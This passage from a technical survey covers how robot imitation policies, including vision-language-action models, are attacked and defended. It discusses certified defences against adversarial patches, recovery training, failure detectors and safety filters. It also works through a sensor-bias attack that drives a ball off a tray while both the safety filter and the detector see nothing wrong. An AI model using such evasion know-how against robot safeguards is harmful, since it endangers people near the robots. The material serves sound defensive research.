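The budget covers the entire run, so an attacker can use it all when the gripper closes. If they instead spread it evenly over the 116 steps of an average Can demonstration, each image gets less than a tenth of it. With $B=\sigma=0.25$, each pixel value then changes by about 0.03 brightness levels on a scale of 255.

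Kumar and colleagues tested the method on policies trained by reinforcement learning for two simple control problems and two Atari games, with 10,000 runs per certificate. In a one-point version of Pong and in Cartpole, where a cart balances a pole, the guaranteed score was higher than an undefended policy's score under an actual attack. In full games of Pong, however, the certificates did not scale with the length of the game.

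Wang, Moore and colleagues (2025) also report, in *CAMP in the Odyssey*, that the guaranteed reward quickly drops to zero as the budget grows. Training the policy to enlarge the certified radius increased the guaranteed reward by up to a factor of two, but the method is for policies that choose among discrete actions.

### Continuous actions with several good answers

The Policy Smoothing theorem makes no assumptions about how the policy was trained. It relies only on whether complete runs succeed or fail, so it also applies to a diffusion policy with continuous actions. It remains to be shown that a camera-based imitation policy can work with enough noise to make the certified budget useful. Sampling is less of an obstacle than it is for single images, since the robot runs the policy once per step. But 10,000 six-second runs would take almost 17 hours, plus the time to put the can back after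 each run.

A high probability of success also doesn't limit what the arm may do in the runs that fail. That requires a limit on the actions themselves. *Breaking the Barrier* (2024) points out that when actions are continuous, smoothing can't guarantee that the action stays the same, but can keep it within a certain region. In *Robust Behavior Cloning Via Global Lipschitz Regularization*, Wu, Jin and colleagues (2025) instead obtain a certificate from the Lipschitz bound, which is hard to use for images.

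The usual way to bound a continuous action is to average the policy's outputs over many noisy inputs. If some outputs steer left around an obstacle and others steer right, the average can point straight at it, as with direct regression. In *Clustered Randomized Smoothing for Stochastic Prediction Functions*, Figueiredo, Mathiesen and colleagues (2026) instead sort the outputs into clusters, such as "left" and "right", discard outliers, and average within each cluster. They then pick a cluster at random in proportion to its size. They also prove a lower bound, which holds for every input within a given radius, on the probability that the result falls into one of several boxes, usually one per cluster.

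The original policy crashed a simulated quadrotor in 36 of 100 flights, compared with 41 for ordinary smoothing with outliers removed and 10 for clustered smoothing. The controller was trained with reinforcement learning and received the drone's exact state, so the experiment doesn't show how well clustered smoothing works with camera images.

The guarantee also applies to only one time step at a time. If each action had a 99% chance of staying in the boxes and the steps were independent, all 116 actions of a Can run would stay in them only 31% of the time. Even actions that stay in the boxes can be dangerous in combination. For example, an attacker might steer the drone into the obstacle by switching its choice between left and right at every step.

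*Probabilistic Reachable-Action Verification of Visuomotor Policies via Set-Based Training* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examines how far the actions of a camera-based imitation policy, which uses flow matching, can change if the camera rotates by up to 1° about each axis and moves by up to 1 mm in each direction. A fixed encoder condenses the image into 32 numbers. The researchers draw a box around these numbers and calculate a region that contains every action the rest of the network could produce from the box. Training keeps this region small while the policy learns to imitate.

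The test used 200 starting positions, each with one random camera shift, and recorded for each the largest change in any movement command over 16 stored states. The second-largest of the 200 values is an upper limit that should hold with 99% probability for a new starting position and random shift. On a task of putting a bowl in a drawer, the new training reduced this limit from 0.191 to 0.111 in the units of the robot's commands (medians of three training runs). Adversarial training reduced it to 0.138, but one of its three policies fell short of the required 85% success rate.

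This guarantee covers random camera shifts, so an attacker could still search for one of the rare shifts that exceed the limit. The calculated region doesn't rule out such shifts, because it starts from the encoder's output and there is no proven bound on how far a camera shift can move those 32 numbers. When Huang and colleagues extended the training to all ten tasks in LIBERO's Long suite, only three policies reached the required success rate, compared with one under ordinary training.

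### Removing a patch without knowing where it is

Defenses against patches can use the fact that the attacker controls only a small region of the image. *PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021) covers parts of an image with masks and compares the labels that a classifier gives to the masked versions. *CertVLA* (Lu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) extends this idea to VLAs, whose actions rarely match exactly across masked versions even without an attack.

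The masks must be placed so that at least one of them covers the patch completely, wherever it is. If each mask is shifted by $s$ pixels from the last and the patch is at most $P$ pixels wide, each mask must be at least $P+s-1$ pixels wide (*PatchCURE*, 2023). For example, if an image is ten pixels wide, the patch is at most two pixels wide and the shift is three pixels, masks four pixels wide are enough. Three of them cover pixels 1–4, 4–7 and 7–10, so any two neighbouring pixels lie under at least one mask. A square image of the same width would need this arrangement in both directions, for a total of nine masks.

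The program runs the policy on the image with each mask $i$ alone, which gives an action $A_i$. It then adds each mask $j$ as well, which gives $A_{ij}$, and calculates

$$z_{ij}=\frac{d(A_{ij},A_i)}{Q_{ij}}$$

Here $d$ is the difference between the two actions and $Q_{ij}$ is a scale for how much this pair of masks normally changes the action. If all the scores for mask $i$ are at most $\tau$, the robot carries out $A_i$.

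Suppose the action is a single sideways movement, and the correct movement is about 2 cm. A patch on pixels 5 and 6 makes the policy output a movement of 3 cm in the opposite direction. Only the second mask covers the patch. Let $Q_{ij}$ be 0.4 cm for every pair and $\tau=1.5$, so the actions may differ by up to 0.6 cm.

| Mask $i$ | $A_i$ | With mask 1 added | With mask 2 added | With mask 3 added | Largest difference | Result |
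|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −3.0 | −3.0 | 1.8 | −2.9 | 4.8 | Rejected |
| 2 | 2.0 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.3 | 0.3 | Accepted |
| 3 | −2.8 | −2.9 | 2.3 | −2.8 | 5.1 | Rejected |

The robot moves 2.0 cm. An attacker who knows the method might design a patch that gets the first row accepted instead. But that row includes a check with mask 2, which hides the patch, so the attacker can't influence its result of 1.8. The row passes only if $A_1$ is within 0.6 cm of 1.8, so the patch could only make the robot move between 1.2 and 2.4 cm. The proof holds for any pattern on the patch, however the attacker made it.

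### Calibration on clean runs

Lu, Peng and colleagues set $Q_{ij}$ and $\tau$ using two separate groups of attack-free runs. In the first group, they record the difference between $A_{ij}$ and $A_i$ each time the robot plans, and set $Q_{ij}$ to the 95th percentile of these differences. A pair of masks that often hides the target object therefore gets a larger tolerance than a pair that covers empty table.

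Each run $e$ in the second group gets a score

$$S_e=\max_q\,\min_i\,\max_j\,z_{ij}$$

where $q$ runs over the moments at which the robot plans. The inner maximum finds the worst check for a given mask, the minimum picks the mask that does best, and the outer maximum takes the most difficult moment of the run. $S_e$ is thus the smallest $\tau$ at which the whole run would pass. With $n$ runs in order of their scores, $\tau$ is the score in position $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$. A new clean run of the same kind then passes with probability at least $1-\alpha$.

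The researchers used $\alpha=0.5$, which allows up to half of clean runs to fail the test. Suppose nine runs have scores of 0.9, 1.1, 1.2, 1.4, 1.5, 1.7, 1.8, 2.2 and 3.1. The fifth score gives $\tau=1.5$, as in the example above, and four of the nine runs exceed it. With $\alpha=0.1$, $\tau$ would be 3.1 and all nine would pass, but the tolerance would grow from 0.6 to 1.24 cm, so the attacker could shift the robot's movement about twice as far.

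If no mask passes, the robot doesn't stop. It carries out the single-mask action with the lowest score found so far, without a guarantee.

### The certificate for a whole run

A run counts as certified only if a mask passes the check every time the robot plans. Each check covers the current scene and any pattern on the patch, so the proof still holds if an attacker reacts over time or the patch moves between checks.

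Lu, Peng and colleagues tested four VLAs in LIBERO under patch and texture attacks. In the table, "certified" refers only to certified runs in which the robot completed the task.

| Policy | Patches: success | Patches: certified | Textures: success | Textures: certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, fine-tuned with double masks | 94.0% | 82.5% | 70.3% | 56.3% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 94.0% | 94.0% | 78.0% | 76.8% |
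| π0 | 83.5% | 61.8% | 84.0% | 62.5% |
| π0.5 | 90.8% | 76.5% | 94.5% | 88.5% |

OpenVLA-OFT's 94% certified success against patches is surprisingly high, because with $\alpha=0.5$ only about half of new runs should pass if they resemble the calibration runs and few scores are tied. The test runs may have been easier, or the calibration set may have been too small to set $\tau$ reliably.

The 94% also covers only the attacks that the researchers tried, so it isn't a lower bound on success under every possible patch. *PatchCleanser* calculates from the clean image whether any permitted patch could change the label, whereas CertVLA's certificate depends on checks made during the attacked run. A different patch can't make a certified action stray beyond the tolerance, but it might prevent certification, for example if an attacker puts it where the only mask that covers it also hides the target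 object.

The real-robot results are much weaker. In a pick-and-place task with ten trials per condition, π0.5 succeeded in 90% of trials without a patch, 40% with a patch, and 60% with both the patch and the defence. Only 30% of the trials were both successful and certified. The improvement from four successes to six could easily be due to chance, and three certified successes in ten are compatible with a true rate between 7% and 65%.

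### From a consistent action to a completed task

The certificate proves that each action was close to one that the policy would have chosen with the patch hidden. That action may still be wrong, since the policy makes mistakes even without an attack and hiding the patch removes part of its view. To guarantee success, Lu, Peng and colleagues also assume that the robot completes the task in every run whose actions are all this close to patch-free predictions. The guarantee depends mostly on this assumption, which could be tested by counting the certified runs that failed, but the certified success rate includes only the successful ones.

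The guarantee also depends on the definition of "close", because $d$ averages the differences across all the numbers in the executed actions, with each difference scaled so that it can't exceed 1. With eight actions of seven numbers each, a completely wrong gripper command at one step adds only 1/56, or about 0.018, to $d$. If the tolerance is at least that large, the robot could drop the object in a certified run.

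The size limit applies to the patch's size in the image, not its physical size. In some experiments, the limit was 38 pixels. A patch that appears 20 pixels wide from 40 cm away appears about 40 pixels wide from 20 cm, so the guarantee can stop applying as the wrist camera approaches. In tests with a fixed mask size, raising the limit reduced both success and certified success. The proof also assumes that the attack alters only one connected region of each camera image, so it does not cover two separate patches, a laser that overexposes the image, or any perturbation of the full image.

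The number of policy evaluations can grow with the square of the number of masks. With $K$ masks, the program may need one evaluation without a mask, $K$ with one mask and $K^2$ with two. That makes 13 for the three masks above and 4,161 for the 8-by-8 grid that the researchers used in some tests. At OpenVLA's 265 milliseconds per evaluation, 4,161 evaluations would take 18 minutes for a single planning step. The program usually needs fewer, because it drops a mask at the first failed check and stops when one passes. Parallel processing would also reduce the time. But a patch that makes the early masks fail slows the robot, and even if the first mask passes, the program needs 66 evaluations, which would take over 17 seconds.

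### Moved objects and pushes

Smoothing and masking both limit how much a false image can change the policy's action when the scene itself is unchanged. If a can has been moved, however, the policy needs to act differently. When that move changes the image by less than the certified radius, the certificate guarantees that the smoothed policy will make the same decision as before, which may be a fault.

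Policy Smoothing gives a guarantee for whole runs, but it relies on a success rate $p$ measured in a particular environment. A heavier can or a push on the arm changes that environment and therefore changes $p$. If researchers included random pushes in the runs they use to estimate $p$, the bound would cover a sensor attack on a robot that also receives such pushes, but not pushes that an attacker chooses.

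Masking doesn't help either, as the ball on the domed tray shows. Suppose a camera watches the tray and someone pushes the ball to 3 cm, where the policy outputs zero because no demonstration went that far. If the policy also outputs zero for the masked images, all the actions agree, so the program would certify every step even though the ball rolls off the tray.

A proof of robustness to pushes would need a limit on the disturbance $w_t$ and a physical model of how the robot and the object respond. It would also have to show that the policy brings them back from every state the push can reach. The stability theorems for imitation learning have this form, but most don't cover policies that use camera images.

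## Tests of defences against physical disturbances

After a push, a robot needs a different action from the one it was about to take, and its demonstrations may not contain that action. One group of defences adds the missing examples before the robot starts work. Another monitors the robot while it works and stops or limits it when something goes wrong.

### Expert corrections on the robot's own mistakes

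DAgger, short for dataset aggregation, is the classic way to teach recovery. Ross and colleagues introduced it along with their bound on accumulating errors. The robot first learns from ordinary demonstrations. In each later round $i$, it runs a mixture of the expert $\pi^*$ and the latest learned policy $\hat\pi_i$,

$$\pi_i=\beta_i\pi^*+(1-\beta_i)\hat\pi_i$$

where $\beta_i$ is the probability that the expert chooses the action. The expert also labels every state the robot visits with the correct action. The new examples join all the earlier ones, and training starts again on the whole set. In the simplest version, the learned policy has full control from the second round on.

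Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a racing game in which the kart could fall off the track. Each round added one lap of data, or about 1,000 examples. Plain behaviour cloning didn't improve with more laps, because the expert's laps were all alike and contained few recoveries. With DAgger, the kart stopped falling off after 15 rounds.

The method is demanding on a real robot because the expert has to label states they didn't choose, and the robot has to physically make its mistakes. *TimelyDAgger* (2026), one of the recent variants for VLAs, concerns when to query the expert.

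DAgger also covers only the states the policy reaches by itself. In the domed-tray example, the policy copies the demonstrator perfectly when the ball is within 2 cm of the centre, and the ball never leaves that range on its own, so DAgger would add no examples at 3 cm unless someone pushed the ball during data collection.

### Noise during the demonstrations

*DART* (Laskey, Lee and colleagues, 2017) adds random noise to the expert's commands while the expert controls the robot. When the noise pushes the robot off course, the expert steers it back, so the dataset includes examples of recovery. Each example records the command the expert intended, without the noise.

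The noise should resemble the mistakes that the learned policy will make. DART estimates these in four steps:

1. Collect some demonstrations and train a first policy $\hat\pi$.
2. Compare its actions with the expert's in the states $x_t$ of the demonstrations.
3. Compute the covariance of the differences and scale it to the error expected from the final policy.
4. Collect more demonstrations with noise of that covariance, then retrain on everything.

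In symbols, for demonstrations of $T$ steps,

$$\hat\Sigma=\frac1T\,\mathbb{E}\sum_t\big(\hat\pi(x_t)-\pi^*(x_t)\big)\big(\hat\pi(x_t)-\pi^*(x_t)\big)^{\!\top},\qquad \Sigma=\frac{\alpha}{T\,\mathrm{tr}(\hat\Sigma)}\,\hat\Sigma$$

where $\alpha$ is the total squared error expected over a run. If the first policy errs mostly sideways, the noise is mostly sideways too.

Four people taught a Toyota robot to push household items aside until it had a clear path to a mustard bottle, using both ordinary behaviour cloning and DART, which adds noise during demonstrations. Each person gave 10 demonstrations without noise and 30 more under each condition. The robot succeeded in 49% of trials after behaviour cloning and in 79% after DART with noise set to three times the measured error. With noise at six times the error, it succeeded in 72%, possibly because the noise made demonstrating too hard. The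 percentages fit 80 trials per condition, so the gain over behaviour cloning is clear, but the difference between the two noise levels could be due to chance.

DART also reduced performance less than DAgger during data collection. On a simulated humanoid, DART's noise lowered the expert's reward by only 5%, while DAgger ran policies whose reward was over 80% lower than the expert's.

However, nobody pushed the Toyota robot during the tests, so its 79% success rate applies to normal conditions. *Recursive Self-Improvement of Visuomotor Policies through Local Recovery Supervision* (2026) treats task success and recovery from a given failure as related but separate outcomes, and tests both. DART's choice of noise has the same limitation as DAgger. The ball policy makes no errors within the demonstrated range, so DART would add no noise. Noise has to match the pushes to prepare the policy for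 them. With a standard deviation of 1 cm per step, for example, the ball would be more than 3 cm from the centre on about 1% of steps, and the demonstrator would show the right correction from those positions.

### Corrections calculated from a learned model

Ke, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *CCIL*, create recovery examples without asking the expert for anything more. They use the demonstrations to train a model $\hat f$ that predicts how an action changes the state. For a demonstrated state $s^*$ and action $a^*$, they then look for a nearby state from which the same action would lead back to $s^*$. A simple approximation is

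$$s^{G}=s^*-\hat f(s^*,a^*)$$

The pair $(s^G,a^*)$ becomes a new training example.

Suppose the ball on the domed tray is at 2 cm and the demonstrator corrects by −1.2 cm, which moves the ball by −1 cm. The formula gives $s^G=2-(-1)=3$ cm, so the new example trains the policy to correct by −1.2 cm when the ball is at 3 cm. This moves the ball to 2.1 cm. The example isn't ideal, because the demonstrator would have corrected by −1.8 cm, but it brings the ball almost back into the demonstrated range.

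Because a learned model is unreliable far from its training data, Ke and colleagues train theirs so that its predictions vary smoothly with its inputs, and they discard examples whose error could be too large. Physical contact makes this harder, and it also makes the stability guarantees harder to obtain.

The method scored highest of the five methods tested on four of eight simulated walking and manipulation tasks with small random errors in readings and actions. On Walker, its average reward was 3,538, compared with 1,923 for behaviour cloning. On Ant, adding noise to the training data worked better, scoring 3,777 compared with the method's 3,338.

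*Data Efficient Behavior Cloning for Fine Manipulation via Continuity-based Corrective Labels* (Deshpande, Ke and colleagues, 2024) tested the method on a real arm holding chopsticks. Success rose from 23% to 83% for picking up a small cube, from 58% to 72% for inserting a gear and from 17% to 48% for picking up a coin. The benefit was greatest when demonstrations were scarce. A motion-capture system supplied the positions, so these results don't show whether the method works from camera images, which Ke and colleagues list as an open problem.

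### Recovery training for diffusion policies and VLAs

A simulator can supply recovery examples with images. *ARSTAG* (2026) describes a program that knows the exact state of the simulated scene and acts as the expert. The researchers shift the arm partway through a task, or make a grasp fail and move the target, and the program replans from there. They keep only the continuations that succeed and leave out the disturbance, so the policy learns the correction but not the mistake. They used data from this system to train a diffusion policy to grasp screws, and its success rate rose from 0% to 62.5% as they increased the number of demonstrations from 50 to 1,000. That experiment varied the amount of data, so it doesn't measure how much the recovery examples contributed.

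*RePO-VLA* (2026) measures recovery more directly. Its simulated test makes a VLA lose its grip, as if the object had slipped or the gripper had closed too early, and the policy has to grasp again. Training first initialises the policy with recovery data, then refines it. Under these failures, success rose from 15.0% for π0.5 to 37.0% for RePO-VLA in what appear to be ordinary scenes, and from 15.4% to 43.0% in what appear to be randomised ones. The researchers had removed all failures and recoveries from π0.5's training data, so the gain combines the effects of better data and a different training method.

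*ReCoVLA* (2026) keeps π0.5 unchanged and adds small recovery controllers. A vision-language model identifies the type of failure, and the robot switches to the controller for that type. Each controller trains by reinforcement learning in simulation for 300,000 steps, then runs on a real Fetch robot without further training. An attacker who causes a type of failure for which there is no controller would get past this defence.

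### Training against an opponent

The most direct preparation for an attacker is to train against one. In Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017), *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, a simulated robot $\mu$ and an opponent $\nu$ play a game with opposite goals:

$$\max_\mu\min_\nu\;\mathbb{E}\sum_t r(s_t,a_t^{\mu},a_t^{\nu})$$

An opponent applies forces to chosen points on the robot, such as its feet, and receives the negative of the robot's reward. Training alternates between improving the robot against a fixed opponent and improving the opponent against a fixed robot. The researchers cap the opponent's force, because the robot would always lose to unlimited force and learn nothing.

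Pinto and colleagues then trained a new opponent against each finished policy. Policies that had been trained against an opponent withstood the new one better than ordinary policies did, and they also coped better with changes in mass and friction.

The claw experiment by Jian and colleagues, described earlier, allows a comparison of random and deliberate disturbances. The table gives success rates over 50 runs per setting, which were reported alongside the trials on the real claw. Disturbance strength is relative to the policy's largest action.

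| Policy | Disturbance | Strength 0.5 | Strength 0.8 | Strength 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Random | 88% | 82% | 38% |
| Ordinary | Learned opponent | 2% | 0% | 0% |
| Trained against opponent | Random | 98% | 94% | 92% |
| Trained against opponent | Learned opponent | 86% | 4% | 2% |

At strength 0.8, the specially trained policy succeeded in 94% of runs under random disturbances but only 4% against the opponent, so random tests alone would have overstated its reliability. Its training did protect it at strength 0.5. In a second task, a rival arm tried to stop the robot from picking up a block, and training against it raised the robot's success rate from about 30% to 50%. The rival learned to push the block off the table or get in the robot's way, which random movements would rarely do.

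These results may still be too favourable, because Jian and colleagues tested the policy against the opponent it had trained with. Vinitsky, Du and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations*, swapped opponents between training runs. Policies trained against a single opponent did well against that opponent but very badly against others of the same strength. The paper gives the example of a walking robot that learns to lean north because its opponent always blows wind from the north, and then falls over in a south wind.

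The proposed remedy is to train the policy against several opponents, picking one at random for each run. Policies trained against three opponents still performed well when their opponents were swapped. When a one-legged hopping robot was tested on new combinations of friction, the average reward was 472 after training without an opponent, 913 with one and 1,598 with three. Randomly varying mass and friction during training gave a similar reward of 1,636, but on a running robot it reduced the reward from 5,592 to 3,656.

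How long a disturbance lasts also matters. *Knocked Off Course* (2026) points out that the force in the tests by Guo and colleagues acts for only a few steps at a time. The original ball policy recovers from any single push of up to 2 cm. But a push of 1.1 cm at every step moves the ball past 2 cm on the fourth step, and the policy stops correcting.

None of the policies in these opponent-training experiments learned by imitation. Researchers could train an imitation policy further against an opponent, but they would need a simulator and a reward, which behaviour cloning was meant to avoid.

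| Method | Simulator | Reward | Further expert time |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAgger | Not required, but avoids real accidents | No | Yes, in every round |
| DART | No | No | No extra demonstrations, but each is harder |
| CCIL | No | No | No |
| ARSTAG's recovery data | Yes | No | No, a program acts as the expert |
| ReCoVLA | Yes | Yes | 40 demonstrations per task for the main policy |
| Training against opponents | Yes | Yes | No |

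### Detecting a failure in progress

A failure detector watches a robot at work and raises an alarm if a run stops looking normal. *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* (2026) describes the usual scheme. Let $w_t$ be the observations and actions of the last few steps. The detector calculates a score $f(w_t)$, which is higher for less familiar histories, and raises an alarm if

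$$f(w_t)>\lambda$$

The designers set the threshold $\lambda$ from successful runs, so they don't have to collect examples of failure.

The detector's threshold $\lambda$ has to be chosen for whole runs. If each normal step had an independent 1% chance of exceeding it, 69% of normal 116-step runs would contain at least one false alarm. Basing $\lambda$ on the highest score in each successful run avoids this, but makes the detector less sensitive.

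Sentinel (2024) monitors both the consistency of a policy's actions and the progress of the task, as *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) explains. It works with policies that generate varied actions, such as diffusion policies. A robot that replans before finishing an action chunk has two predictions for the same moments. If they differ sharply, the policy may be in an unfamiliar situation. But a robot can also repeat a useless movement consistently, and only the progress check would catch that. FAIL-Detect (2025) relies on signs of the policy's uncertainty.

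An unusual scene doesn't always lead to failure, so a detector that flags every one will stop the robot too often. *Failure Identification in Imitation Learning via Statistical and Semantic Filtering* (Rolland, Mayran de Chamisso and Mouret, 2026) presents FIDeL, a detector that passes suspicious moments to a vision-language model, which classifies them as harmless or not. On recordings of real robot tasks, FIDeL improved the accuracy of failure detection by 17.38% over existing methods, and improved AUROC for anomalies in general by 5.30%. AUROC is the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen anomaly higher than a randomly chosen normal case. Neither figure measures the number of false alarms per run or the delay before an alarm.

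A detector's delay can determine whether its alarm is useful. Suppose a backup policy can bring the ball back from up to 4 cm. After a 3 cm push, the original policy does nothing and the ball passes 4 cm on the fourth step, so the backup has to take over within three steps, or 0.15 seconds at 20 steps a second. A slower detector could still trigger a stop, but the ball would keep rolling on a domed tray.

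Rolland and colleagues aim to detect rare events such as hardware faults, defective parts and unexpected human actions. An attacker could instead search for the most harmful disturbance that keeps the score below $\lambda$. The hazardous layouts in *EnvTrap* suggest that this can be easy. The policies usually began exactly as they did in the safe layouts, so a detector based only on those first actions would have missed the hazard.

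### Overriding unsafe actions

A safety filter sits between the policy and the motors. It uses a physical model to predict where each action would lead, and replaces dangerous actions with the closest safe one. If the ball must stay within 4 cm of the centre and an attacker can push it by at most $\bar w$ per step, the filter solves

$$\min_u\,|u-\pi(o)|\quad\text{subject to}\quad |1.1\,x+u|\le 4-\bar w$$

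With $\bar w=0$, the filter would let the ball roll from 3 cm to 3.99 cm while the policy did nothing, then hold it at 4 cm. The ball stays on the tray but doesn't return to the centre, so the robot is safe without completing its task.

In principle, this works against deliberate pushes as well as random ones, because the condition covers every push up to $\bar w$. It fails if the attacker pushes harder than that, the motors are too weak for the required correction, or the model is wrong. A model for a robot arm would also have to predict what happens on contact, which is much harder than predicting the ball's movement.

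### False readings mislead the safeguards too

The filter also needs to know $x$, the true position. If it reads the same sensor as the policy, one false signal can deceive both. Suppose an attacker adds 0.2 cm to the ball's position reading and then raises this bias by 10% per step, the rate at which the ball rolls away by itself. Let $r_t=x_t+b_t$ be the reading and $b_t$ the bias. Then

$$r_{t+1}=1.1\,x_t-0.6\,r_t+1.1\,b_t=0.5\,r_t$$

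The reading halves at every step, just as if the robot were correcting a real push of 0.2 cm.

| Step | Bias | Reading | True position |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.52 | 0.00 | −0.52 |
| 20 | 1.35 | 0.00 | −1.35 |
| 32 | 4.22 | 0.00 | −4.22 |

The ball leaves the safe area after 32 steps, or 1.6 seconds, and the filter never intervenes. A failure detector that compares each reading with the predicted one also detects nothing after the first step, even with a perfect model. Without an independent sensor, this attack is therefore harder to detect than a constant bias, but the attacker must know how quickly the ball's error grows.

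Training for recovery doesn't solve this problem either. It teaches the policy the right action for more states, but a false reading makes the policy respond to the wrong state. A ball policy trained to recover from 4 cm still settles at −1.2 cm under a constant 1 cm bias. It would even correct falsely reported errors of 3 cm, which the original policy ignored.

Recovery training can help once the readings are accurate again. If an attacker slowly raises the bias to 3 cm and then ends the attack, the ball is left at −3.6 cm. The original policy does nothing at that distance, but the retrained one brings the ball back. *Beyond Patch Removal* (2026) studies what happens to VLAs after an attack ends. It compares patches with other disturbances that cause action errors of the same size, and in one case also in a persistent direction, to separate the effect of the optimised pattern from that of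 being pushed off course. The researchers also trained an add-on to recover from the states the attack leaves behind.

### Limits on force and speed

A limit on the motors doesn't depend on what the policy believes about the scene. Suppose an arm with an effective moving mass $m$ hits a fixed object of stiffness $k$ at speed $v$. If the motors stop pushing at that moment, all the kinetic energy goes into compressing the object, and the peak force is

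$$F=v\sqrt{mk}$$

For a mass of 5 kg, a stiffness of 75,000 newtons per metre and a speed of 0.25 metres per second, the estimated contact force is about 153 newtons. At 1 metre per second, it is about 612 newtons. The motors may keep pushing after contact, so the robot also needs a limit on their force. Moving slowly also gives a detector more time to respond. During a one-second delay, the arm travels 25 cm at the lower speed and 1 metre at the higher speed.

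These limits protect people only if they do not depend on the falsified readings. In the magnetic-tag attack on a gripper, the controller held the measured force between 1.3 and 2 newtons, so a false offset of −10 newtons would have raised the real force to between 11.3 and 12 newtons. A separate circuit that caps the motor current at the equivalent of 4 newtons would limit the real force to that level, whatever the touch sensor's reading. Speed limits have a similar weakness if they rely on joint sensors, which attackers can also falsify. A slipping clutch or a motor too weak to cause injury works without any sensor reading. The policy's computer should also be unable to change the limits, because an attacker who took over that computer could otherwise remove them.

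Low limits rule out some tasks, since a robot that can exert only 4 newtons can't lift a heavy pan. They also restrict only the robot's own movements, so they don't reduce the force of a person shoving the arm. Even a slow, gentle arm can still pull away the object that supports a heavy load, as in *EnvTrap*, or push a needle into the wrong tissue.
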